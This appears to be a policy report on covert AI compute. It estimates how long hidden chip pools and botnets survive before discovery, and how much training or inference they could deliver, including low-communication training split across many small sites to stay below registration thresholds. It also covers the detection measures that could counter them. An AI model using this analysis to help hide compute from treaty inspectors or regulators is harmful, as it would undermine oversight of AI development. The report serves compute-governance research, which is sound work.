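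The weak point in *AI 2040*'s argument is that a secret project can copy a more efficient method as soon as it becomes public, and no inspector can take it back. The agreement in the paper therefore tries to slow the discovery of new methods and lets progress come mainly from larger data centres, which a hidden project can't copy. Some readers doubt that regulators could slow discovery much. One predicts that regulators would slow it by no more than a factor of two and would do better to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

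How much a hidden pool of chips matters also depends on what the agreement allows. One of the scenario's authors writes that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under their plan, because legal computing power keeps growing, but might bring a large one if everyone else had stopped. An agreement that freezes AI development would therefore need inspectors to find much smaller sites than one that allows it to continue in the open.

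Under the strictest limits, a data centre could break the rules and still be too small to detect by its size. A cluster of 320 H100e could break Scher and colleagues' proposed ban in 90 days, but it would draw only a thirtieth of the power of the smallest site that satellites can reliably recognise, so inspectors would have to find it through chip records or informants. Alexander expects the problem to grow within a few decades, because once a dangerous model needs only the hardware of a university laboratory, no agreement could work without trust.

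Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty keeps all newly made chips under control, inspectors have to find only the hidden chips that existed when the treaty began. That stock can't grow, and it shrinks as chips wear out, while inspectors can keep looking. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks that most of the chips would fail after about five years.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, ranks the collapse of the agreement as a larger risk than a covert project. Both countries could then use their declared data centres for anything they liked, and in the scenario those data centres hold at least 98.5% of the chips.

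## How long does a covert pool last?

A covert pool loses machines one at a time as their owners restart, clean or replace them. This loss, called node churn, reduces the pool's output unless the operator keeps adding machines. Somebody may also find the whole pool and shut it down, which stops all output at least until the operator rebuilds it.

Two old botnets of Windows PCs show that the time an operator keeps control can differ greatly from the time the machines stay infected. Security companies cut Conficker's operators off from most of their machines in early 2009, a few months after the malware appeared, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, as Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). Sality's operator kept control for 23 years, but the botnet shrank from a peak of one million machines (Techzine, *Police take down 23-year-old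 Sality botnet*) to little more than 15,000.

### How quickly do machines drop out?

A pool stays the same size when new machines replace the ones that leave:

machines in the pool = new machines per day × average lifetime in days

An operator who adds 100 machines a day and keeps each one for 30 days will eventually have about 3,000. The size of the pool is the number of machines added per day times the average number of days each one stays. This rule is called Little's law, and volunteer computing offers a check on it. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (Heien, Kondo and Anderson, 2010) covers 2.7 million computers that took part in SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilisations, over less than five years. About 1,600 computers joined each day and stayed for 192 days on average, so the rule predicts a pool of about 300,000. The project had 300,000 to 350,000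 active computers at a time.

The length of stay varied widely around the average. Half of the computers left within 71 days, and the longer one had stayed, the less likely it was to leave. The curve that Heien and colleagues fitted to the data implies that a third of new computers leave in their first month, but only 8% of those that have stayed a year leave in the next month.

Computers with better hardware also tended to leave sooner, and the researchers could not explain why. This would be a problem for anyone running AI on a botnet, since the few PCs with gaming cards supply most of the computing power. The pattern may be partly an artefact, because better computers were usually newer, and one that joined in 2009 could not show a three-year lifetime in data that ended in 2010.

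Infected PCs can last much longer than volunteers' computers. After Conficker peaked around the end of 2010, the number of infected machines fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. In the median country the decline was 37% a year, which halves the number in about 18 months. Across countries, it ranged from 23% to over 50% a year. Asghari and colleagues found that national centres for helping people clean their computers made no visible difference. But owners had little reason to act, because Conficker's operators had abandoned it. Owners would notice a PC running AI at full load much sooner, so Conficker's lifetime is probably close to the longest an operator could hope for.

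Malware on routers, cameras and similar devices often exists only in working memory, so a restart removes it. Raptor Train, a Chinese botnet of such devices, kept each one for an average of 17 days, according to Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen. It still had about 30,000 devices in August 2024. Maintaining that number required nearly 1,800 new infections a day, or over 600,000 a year. Black Lotus Labs counted only somewhat more than 200,000 devices from mid-2023 onwards, so many of those infections were probably repeats. The Hacker News (2024) also interprets the short lifetimes as a sign that the operators could reinfect devices at will.

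Reinfection can be rare, however. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* followed 220 internet customers with Mirai-infected devices. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without anyone telling the owner, and only 5% of the customers who got rid of Mirai were reinfected within five months. Emailing owners had no effect, but cutting off their internet access until they dealt with the problem removed 92% of infections within 14 days.

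The rule can also be used to estimate a lifetime from a pool's size and turnover. The proxy network SocksEscort had about 8,000 routers in February 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service* gives the total of 369,000 as internet addresses offered since the summer of 2020, not devices infected over 16 years. That is about 180 new addresses a day. If the network was always about the same size, each address lasted about 45 days, and the routers behind them lasted at least that long.

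The table shows how many machines an operator would have to add to keep a pool of 30,000.

| Machines | Average lifetime | New machines needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker PCs | about 2 years | 40 |
| SETI@home computers | 192 days | 160 |
| SocksEscort addresses | about 45 days | 670 |
| Raptor Train devices | 17 days | 1,800 |
| Mozi devices | 2 days | 15,000 |

Mozi, in the last row, is a botnet of routers and video recorders that spreads by itself. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) measured an average lifetime of 49 hours and a median of about 10 hours. The study tracked devices by an identifier that changes with each new infection, so a device that catches Mozi repeatedly counts as several short-lived ones.

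A pool of short-lived machines shrinks quickly if its supply of new ones stops. At a constant dropout rate, a pool like Raptor Train would lose half its devices in 12 days and 97% in two months. If a pool's PCs lasted as long as Conficker's, over 90% of them would remain after two months.

### What have takedowns achieved?

Authorities who take down a botnet usually seize or block the systems that send it commands. The infected machines stay in people's homes and remain vulnerable, so the old operator may regain control of them or a rival may take them over. Defenders' mistakes let Conficker's operators back into part of their botnet twice in March 2009. Asghari and colleagues describe the later takedown of another botnet, Gameover Zeus, as a tug of war, and found that up to 15% of the machines in Gameover Zeus also had Conficker.

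Kimwolf, the botnet of TV boxes, has recovered from takedowns at least once. It appeared between August and October 2025, depending on the source, and was taken down twice that December. *Kimwolf v7 Hides DDoS Traffic Behind Chrome Fingerprints and Ethereum* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks had found a rebuilt version by 3 February 2026. Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks* also describes repeated recoveries.

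Authorities moved against Kimwolf and its parent Aisuru in March 2026, and police in Canada arrested Kimwolf's alleged leader in May. But Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV* points out that the rebuilt version was running before March, so the authorities hit a system that the operators were abandoning. How much of Kimwolf survived is unclear.

Figures from StormWall, a company that sells protection against traffic attacks, suggest that any relief was brief. Attacks on Russian targets fell 26% in April but by May were 94% above their March level, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). Attack counts can rise without any change in the number of infected devices, and other botnets may have carried out these attacks. Several were already competing for the same devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets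 Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). When one botnet loses its devices, the others can take them over.

Other botnets have outlasted takedowns. After HUMAN disrupted the first BADBOX in 2023, its successor grew to more than 100 times as many devices. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reports that Moobot was still active in August 2026, more than two years after a court-authorised operation against it. Mozi can persist without an operator. Someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent it a self-destruct command in late 2023, but Mohammed and colleagues still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. They think its creators could revive it.

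Some of the latest takedowns are too recent to judge. The FBI and Google took down the proxy network NetNut and the related botnet Popa in the summer of 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). On 31 August, the security firm CrowdStrike cut the Sality botnet's machines off from their operator. The U.S. Department of Justice announced no arrests in *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, and the operator may try to rebuild (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

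| Botnet | First major takedown | Approximate age at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimwolf | December 2025 | 3 months |
| Aisuru | March 2026 | 1.5 years |
| Mozi | late 2023 | 4 years |
| Raptor Train | September 2024 | 4 years |
| SocksEscort | March 2026 | 16 years |
| Sality | August 2026 | 23 years |

These botnets ran for a combined 49 years or so before their six takedowns, which is about one takedown for every eight years of operation, or a discovery hazard of about 0.12 per year. The sample is small and far from random. Including botnets that are still running would lower the rate, and including short-lived ones that nobody wrote about would raise it.

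The figure also reflects how long authorities took to act, because researchers had known about Sality for many years before anyone shut it down. Police who find a warehouse of illegal AI chips can unplug them and take them away, so the owner can't recover them the way a botnet operator recovers infected TV boxes.

### How long did smuggling schemes run?

The large alleged smuggling schemes ran for one to three years before the public heard of them. Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware from its founding in 2023 until at least November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. The orders in the Supermicro case date from 2024 and 2025. The charges came in March 2026, well after officials had blocked the shipments, so counting up to that date would overstate how long the scheme ran.

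Exposing a scheme like this stops the supply of new chips, but US prosecutors can't seize the servers that reached China before the charges, and those can keep working for years. How long a smuggling route lasts is therefore a poor guide to how long the resulting pool lasts.

### A simple model of discovery

If the discovery hazard is constant at h per year, the chance that a pool is still running after T years is:

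chance of survival = e^(−hT)

A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. A hazard of 2 per year means that a covert pool has about a 0.55% chance of being discovered on any given day (2 ÷ 365) and lasts six months on average. Its chance of surviving 100 days is e^(−0.55), or about 58%, and its chance of surviving a year is e^(−2), or about 14%.

The average running time within a planned period of T years comes from adding up the chance that the pool is still running at each moment:

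expected running time = (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ h

For h = 2 and a period of one year, this is 0.43 years, or about five months. Most pools in this example wouldn't last long enough to finish a year-long project, but an operator who could use the output as it was produced would get over 40% of a year's computation on average.

The table compares this example with hazards from real cases. The hazard for Iranian mines assumes that the authorities found about a third of illegal mining machines in a year, as the official figures imply. The hazard for Kimwolf assumes that the three months it lasted before the first takedown were typical.

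| Hazard per year | Basis | Survives 100 days | Survives one year | Expected running time in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | six botnets | 97% | 89% | 11.3 months |
| 0.4 | Iranian mining machines | 90% | 67% | 9.9 months |
| 2 | worked example | 58% | 14% | 5.2 months |
| 4 | Kimwolf | 33% | 2% | 2.9 months |

The choice of hazard matters much more for long projects than for short ones. From the first row to the third, the chance of surviving 100 days falls by less than half, but the chance of surviving a year falls by more than a factor of six.

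The formula assumes that discovery ends a pool permanently, but many botnets recover. A pool with a hazard of 2 per year would run for an average of six months before each takedown. If it then took two months to recover, about the longest that Kimwolf can have needed after December 2025, it would be available 75% of the time.

### Why the hazard may not be constant

A project leaves more evidence as it grows, because each new employee may talk and each new site or purchase adds to the records that investigators can find. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, considers a project that divides its chips among tens of thousands of small sites. MIRI argues that technicians would have to visit every site, that nobody could guarantee their silence, and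 that inspectors who found one site might trace the others from it.

Small risks at each site add up across a large network. If each of 20,000 sites had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the whole network, the combined hazard would be 2 per year.

A rising hazard favours short projects. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily to 4 per year after twelve months, for an average of 2. The chance of surviving the year is 14%, the same as with a constant hazard of 2, but the chance of surviving 100 days is 86% instead of 58%, and the expected running time is about seven months instead of five. A pool that survived the first year would have about a 0.2% chance of surviving a second if the hazard kept rising at the same rate, compared with 14% if the hazard were constant.

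The hazard could also fall. Buying chips and fitting out a building attract attention, and a finished site with a settled staff may attract much less. The average hazard among surviving pools can also fall when no individual pool is getting safer, because investigators catch the careless operators first. If half of all pools have a hazard of 4 per year and half have 0.2, the average starts at 2.1. After a year, 98% of the survivors are from the safer half, and the average is below 0.3. An estimate based on pools that have already lasted for years would therefore greatly understate the hazard for a new one.

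Churn can also raise the discovery hazard. An operator who has to infect 1,800 devices a day gives researchers 1,800 chances a day to observe an infection. An established data centre also needs replacements, but far fewer.

### Hardware failure without the manufacturer's help

AI chips fail often enough to matter in a large cluster. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about five interruptions a day. The 320 chips that could break the strictest proposed training ban in 90 days would have about one a week.

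Many of these failures are software or network faults that need only a restart, but each one can stop the whole training run. With 10,000 chips, a failure occurs about every five hours of running. Taking half an hour to recover from each failure wastes 9% of the operator's total time, and taking two hours wastes 29%. Meta kept its losses below 10% with largely automatic recovery. A small secret team might do worse, although with 320 chips even a two-hour recovery would waste only about 1%.

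Meta attributed about 220 of the interruptions to faulty chips or their memory. If each of those faults meant replacing a chip, about 9% of all the chips would need replacing in a year, or 900 in a pool of 10,000. A legitimate owner can send failed chips back to the manufacturer, but Nvidia refuses to service smuggled ones, so their owner has to keep spares, find an independent repairer or accept a shrinking pool.

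Chip failures do more damage because chips are grouped into servers. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers of eight. At a 9% annual failure rate and without repairs, fewer than 600 servers would still have all eight working chips after a year. An owner who could move working chips between servers would have more than 1,100 complete ones. Incomplete servers can still run smaller models, but they are awkward to include in a large training run.

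Where the authorities tolerate smuggled chips, owners can pay for repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that workshops in Shenzhen were repairing hundreds of banned Nvidia chips a month. Repairs would be much riskier for an owner hiding from the local government, since each one lets another person know about the hardware.

For a short project, losing chips matters much less than the risk of discovery. If failed chips are never replaced, expected output follows the same formula as before, with the annual failure rate added to the discovery hazard, h. When h is 2 per year, a 9% annual failure rate reduces the expected output of a one-year project by only 3%. Over five years with h at 0.12 per year, it reduces expected output by 18%, from 3.8 years' worth of full operation to 3.1. These figures assume that chips fail no faster as they age, so the loss could be considerably larger for a state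 that hid chips for many years.

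## How much training or inference could a covert pool deliver?

A pool's training capacity depends on how many chips it has, how well it uses them and how long they run. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, 1,000 H100e would deliver:

1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This assumes that fast links connect the chips and that nobody finds them first. With a discovery hazard of 2 per year, a pool has a 58% chance of going undiscovered for 100 days.

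*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the compute used to train several well-known models. The developers reported the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The table compares these models and two discussed earlier with pools of different sizes.

| Pool | FLOP in 100 days | Nearest well-known training run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 3.4 × 10^23 | Llama 2, 2023 (8.4 × 10^23) |
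| 1,000 H100e | 3.4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 (3.3 × 10^24) |
| 10,000 H100e | 3.4 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1, 2024 (3.8 × 10^25) |
| 100,000 H100e | 3.4 × 10^26 | Grok 4, 2025 (5 × 10^26) |

Rahman also gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP). A pool of 10,000 H100e could match GPT-4's total in two months and GPT-5's in a little over six.

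If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest in late 2026 took about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A pool of 100,000 H100e would need four years to match that, and a pool of 1,000 would need 400 years.

A pool of 1,000 H100e could still train a large modern model. In September 2026 the open AI project Marin began training one with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter used per token, the training takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The pool could do that in 73 days at 40% utilisation, or 116 days at 25%.

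Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Rahman uses an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at that rate an equally good model would need about a sixtieth of the compute by December 2026, or 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A pool of 100 H100e could supply that in 100 days.

The illicit actor would have to know the best current methods, some of which companies keep secret, and have enough good data. Rahman points out that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need tens of trillions of tokens of unique text, more than anyone has assembled from the open web. Better methods make a small pool more capable, but they don't bring it closer to the frontier because legal developers benefit from them too.

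An illicit actor could also further train a model that someone else has published. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban such training above 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100e would deliver in three days.

### What changes when the machines are scattered

The simplest way to train a model on many machines is to give each one a copy of the model and a share of the data. After every step, the machines combine their corrections to the parameters, and none can continue until the exchange is complete. Epoch AI calculates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 million bits per second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

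Memory also limits training. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so even a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 130 gigabytes, far more than a gaming card has. The operator can split the model so that each machine holds only a few of its layers, but then each machine must pass intermediate results to the next for every piece of text. This communication is less of a bottleneck for larger models, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that machines exchange but quadruples the computation they do between exchanges.

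Scattered machines also differ in speed, and some drop out without warning. A chain of machines runs only as fast as its slowest machine, and conventional training software stops when one drops out. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sends more work to faster machines and routes around missing ones. In their tests on a model with a billion parameters, training tolerated tenfold differences in speed and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the regular exchanges.

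### Low-communication training and its cost

The best-known method for training over slow links is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, and all continue from the result. Exchanging data once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in quality. Later versions send less precise numbers, or only the most important changes, and let the chips keep working during the transfer.

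The loss grows with the number of sites, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is worse than a single model trained on all the data. Epoch AI estimates this loss from experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues, in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so eight sites need about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, 64 sites need 2.25 times as much, 512 need 3.4 times and 10,000 need about six times, which is Epoch AI's figure.

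On this estimate, 100,000 H100e spread over 10,000 sites would perform 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but the resulting model would be only as good as one trained with 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. The lower figure is still close to the estimated training compute for GPT-5.

Nobody has tested anything near 10,000 sites. Rahman's model of the same losses is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. The penalty seems to shrink as models get larger, so a factor of six could overstate it for a very large model. That factor could also understate the penalty, because it leaves out the losses from compressing the data.

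### The largest decentralised runs

Several companies have trained models openly over the internet, using machines that volunteers or paid contributors supplied. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP on up to 112 H100s.

The most capable model from such a run is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Rahman puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took nearly twice the compute. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, also describes the two models as equal and notes that Llama 2 dates from 2023.

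Each contributor to Covenant-72B had to supply at least eight B200s. On average, about 17 contributors took part at a time, totalling about 135 chips, or 340 H100e. They computed for 20 minutes, exchanged data for 70 seconds and repeated the cycle. The 94.5% utilisation that Lidin and colleagues report is the share of time the chips spent computing. Each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens per cycle, or roughly 20% of the chips' peak speed. A covert pool that ran at this pace would deliver half as much as the 40% in the first table implies.

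The best evidence on gaming cards comes from Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained with their Agora system in May and June 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, though no more than about 60 at a time. The run took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP and achieved 63% of the efficiency of a comparable run on H100s in a data centre. The cards had a combined peak speed of about 40 H100e and did as much work as 22 H100s would at 40% utilisation.

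The cards ran at about 24% of their peak speed, while the earlier estimate for a botnet of PCs assumed 6%. At 24%, the botnet's gaming cards would match about 800 H100s instead of 205.

But few home PCs could have joined Pluralis-8B. Each contributor needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the mid-range card in the botnet example, and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Half had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so many of the machines were probably servers. Pluralis also supplied 44 reliable machines, which alone handled the first and last parts of the model.

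Turnover would also be a problem for a botnet. Contributors' machines joined the Pluralis-8B run 669 times in about five weeks, so by Little's law the average stay was about three days. A new machine took around eight hours to catch up with the others before its work counted. In a botnet like Mozi, where the median device lasts ten hours, nearly half the machines would drop out before contributing anything.

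Some later projects have more parameters but involved much less training. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a model with 100 billion parameters, split among single A100s in five American data centres. It trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, but the run lasted only two days and used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a 600th of Covenant-72B's total. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a model with 107 billion parameters that it trained in July 2025, but the parameter count does not establish how much compute the training used.

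| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | H100s that could do the same in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 18 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 85 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 140 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 9 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 0.2 |

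Nous Research's Consilience model scored 24.2% on the general knowledge test, no better than guessing among four answers. Large training runs over the internet can therefore produce poor models, though the cause here may have been the data or the training method rather than the scattered machines.

The network that trained Covenant-72B also planned a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), but no report of its completion had emerged by early December 2026. Another group trained an 8-billion-parameter model on gaming cards for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). At $3 an hour, that sum would rent enough H100 time for about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

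### Could scattered hardware reach the frontier?

In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade.

INTELLECT-1 used only the basic form of DiLoCo and modest compression. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger to be trained over the same connections. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so the compute could grow 64-fold. Continuing to compute during exchanges would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's total to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 3% of Grok 4's compute, so reaching the frontier would take further improvements that nobody has yet combined at scale.

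Covenant-72B partly confirmed the calculation three months later. It has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, yet its exchanges took 70 seconds, compared with about eight minutes for INTELLECT-1. But its total compute was only eight times as high, so the 64-fold increase remains untested.

Epoch AI looked at two large existing networks to judge how much hardware such projects might attract. One of them, Folding@home, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. This figure assumes that the network's full speed goes to useful training. If only 24% did, as with Pluralis-8B, the total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

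Bitcoin miners have equipment and buildings worth about $30 billion. Their machines can't train AI models, but the same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre capable of a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin is therefore evidence of how much people will invest in a decentralised network that pays them.

Epoch AI also found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. The largest decentralised runs then used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, so they would take more than five years to catch up if both trends continued. Growth seems to have slowed since. Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and another 20-fold increase would have brought the largest run of 2026 to about 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, and the runs that followed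 it were smaller.

A covert pool has an even harder task than these projects, which can advertise, pay contributors and turn away unsuitable machines. A criminal has to use whatever hardware is available. A state that already has tens of thousands of chips is in a much better position. It would not need to recruit anyone, and could use low-communication training to combine sites that are each too small to attract attention.

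### Unregistered hardware and how to find it

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, even if each site had too little hardware to require registration under any proposed rule. This prediction comes from a simulator and extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies of a model than the experiments used. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the precise values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

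Rahman also rates measures that could expose or prevent such a project. The ratings are judgements rather than test results.

| Measure | Against criminals and companies | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | high | low | very low |
| Registration limit based on memory | medium | medium | low |
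| Inspections at short notice | medium | medium | low |
| Limits on internet speed | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

Rahman recommends the first four measures. A registry would be especially useful because scattered training wastes compute, so an illicit actor would have to keep more chips unregistered than if it trained in a single data centre. Whistleblowing also becomes more likely as the number of sites grows. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and in 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to create a similar scheme for chip smuggling. Inspections have a precedent in a treaty that took effect in 2011, which let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year.

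Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses only arithmetic speed to define which clusters owners must register. Rahman would close this gap with a memory limit, also requiring registration for any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Illicit training would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half. MIRI, where Rahman works, writes that it would nearly double the cost of training a frontier-scale model. MIRI has adopted the limit in its proposal and thinks that, together with the other measures, it would make a secret network highly unlikely to survive.

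A cloud provider can measure what its own machines are doing, while an internet provider sees mostly encrypted traffic from buildings it knows little about. Traffic monitoring can therefore rate low even if, as Seferis and Fist believe, cloud providers could detect a divided training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. But cloud monitoring is less accurate when a customer spreads the work among providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to mislead it.

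Chips that count their own operations would give inspectors better evidence, but they are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began now, they would become widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034, and older chips would still lack the feature. Rahman's location checks also depend on features that current chips don't have. Whistleblower schemes and inspections could start much sooner because they need no new hardware.

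### Running models instead of training them

Scattered hardware is much better suited to inference than to training, because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate. A pool's memory determines how many copies it can hold, and the speed of that memory largely determines how fast they produce text.

For example, an operator with 100 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could fit more copies of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but this can make the model's answers worse.

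| Bits per parameter | Memory for one copy | H100s per copy | Copies on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,070 GB | 16 | 6 |
| 8 | 535 GB | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 268 GB | 4 | 25 |

Each copy of the model can handle many conversations at once. With 8-bit storage, an eight-chip server has about 105 gigabytes left for the conversations' working data. If each conversation needs one gigabyte, the server can handle about 100 at once, and the whole pool about 1,200. Long tasks, such as writing software, might need ten gigabytes each, which would reduce the pool's total to about 120.

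The server's memory can deliver 26.8 trillion bytes per second. Each token uses about 4% of the model's parameters, but different tokens use different ones, so the server must read nearly all of the model's 535 gigabytes to generate one token for each of 100 conversations. It can do this about 50 times per second, which gives each conversation about 50 tokens per second and all 100 together about 5,000. Across 12 servers, the limit is about 60,000 tokens per second.

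Real systems fall short of this limit. At half the speed, each of the 1,200 conversations would still get 25 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. At that rate, the pool would produce about 2.6 billion tokens a day.

If arithmetic speed were the only limit, eight H100s could in theory process 344,000 tokens per second in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming two operations per parameter used. That is nearly 70 times the limit that memory imposes.

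The 12 servers could be in 12 different buildings and produce just as much text. The same is true of home PCs if the model is small enough. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about four gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a mid-range gaming card. The botnet in the earlier example would have about 27,000 such cards online at a time, so it could run that many copies of a small model. It would struggle to run even one copy of Marin's model at a useful speed, because each copy needs 23 or more PCs, which would have to exchange data for every token.

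Inference can also help improve a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which machines can do separately. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself.

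### Misuse that needs very little compute

Some harmful uses of AI need very little hardware. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated the compute needed for several kinds of AI-driven campaign, including disinformation, fraudulent emails, voice cloning and faked images. Puri based the size of each campaign on a real case, measured the compute needed to generate its text, images or sound, and used Monte Carlo simulation to account for uncertainty. Ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, introduced in 2017, would provide more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign studied. Their combined speed is about 1.3 H100e.

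The estimate assumes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that such models can carry out these campaigns. It covers only generating the material, while a real campaign would also need accounts, targets and some way to collect money. A campaign much larger than the historical cases would need more compute.

Small models are improving quickly. Puri examined more than 5,000 published language models and found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Test scores can exaggerate this progress, because some developers tune their models to do well on the tests.

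These campaigns need so little hardware that a criminal could buy it legally and would not need a covert pool. Governments could not easily prevent this by lowering compute thresholds, because Puri found that ordinary work such as protein research and speech transcription takes more compute than any of the campaigns. Limits on compute could still restrain uses whose harm grows with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous drones.
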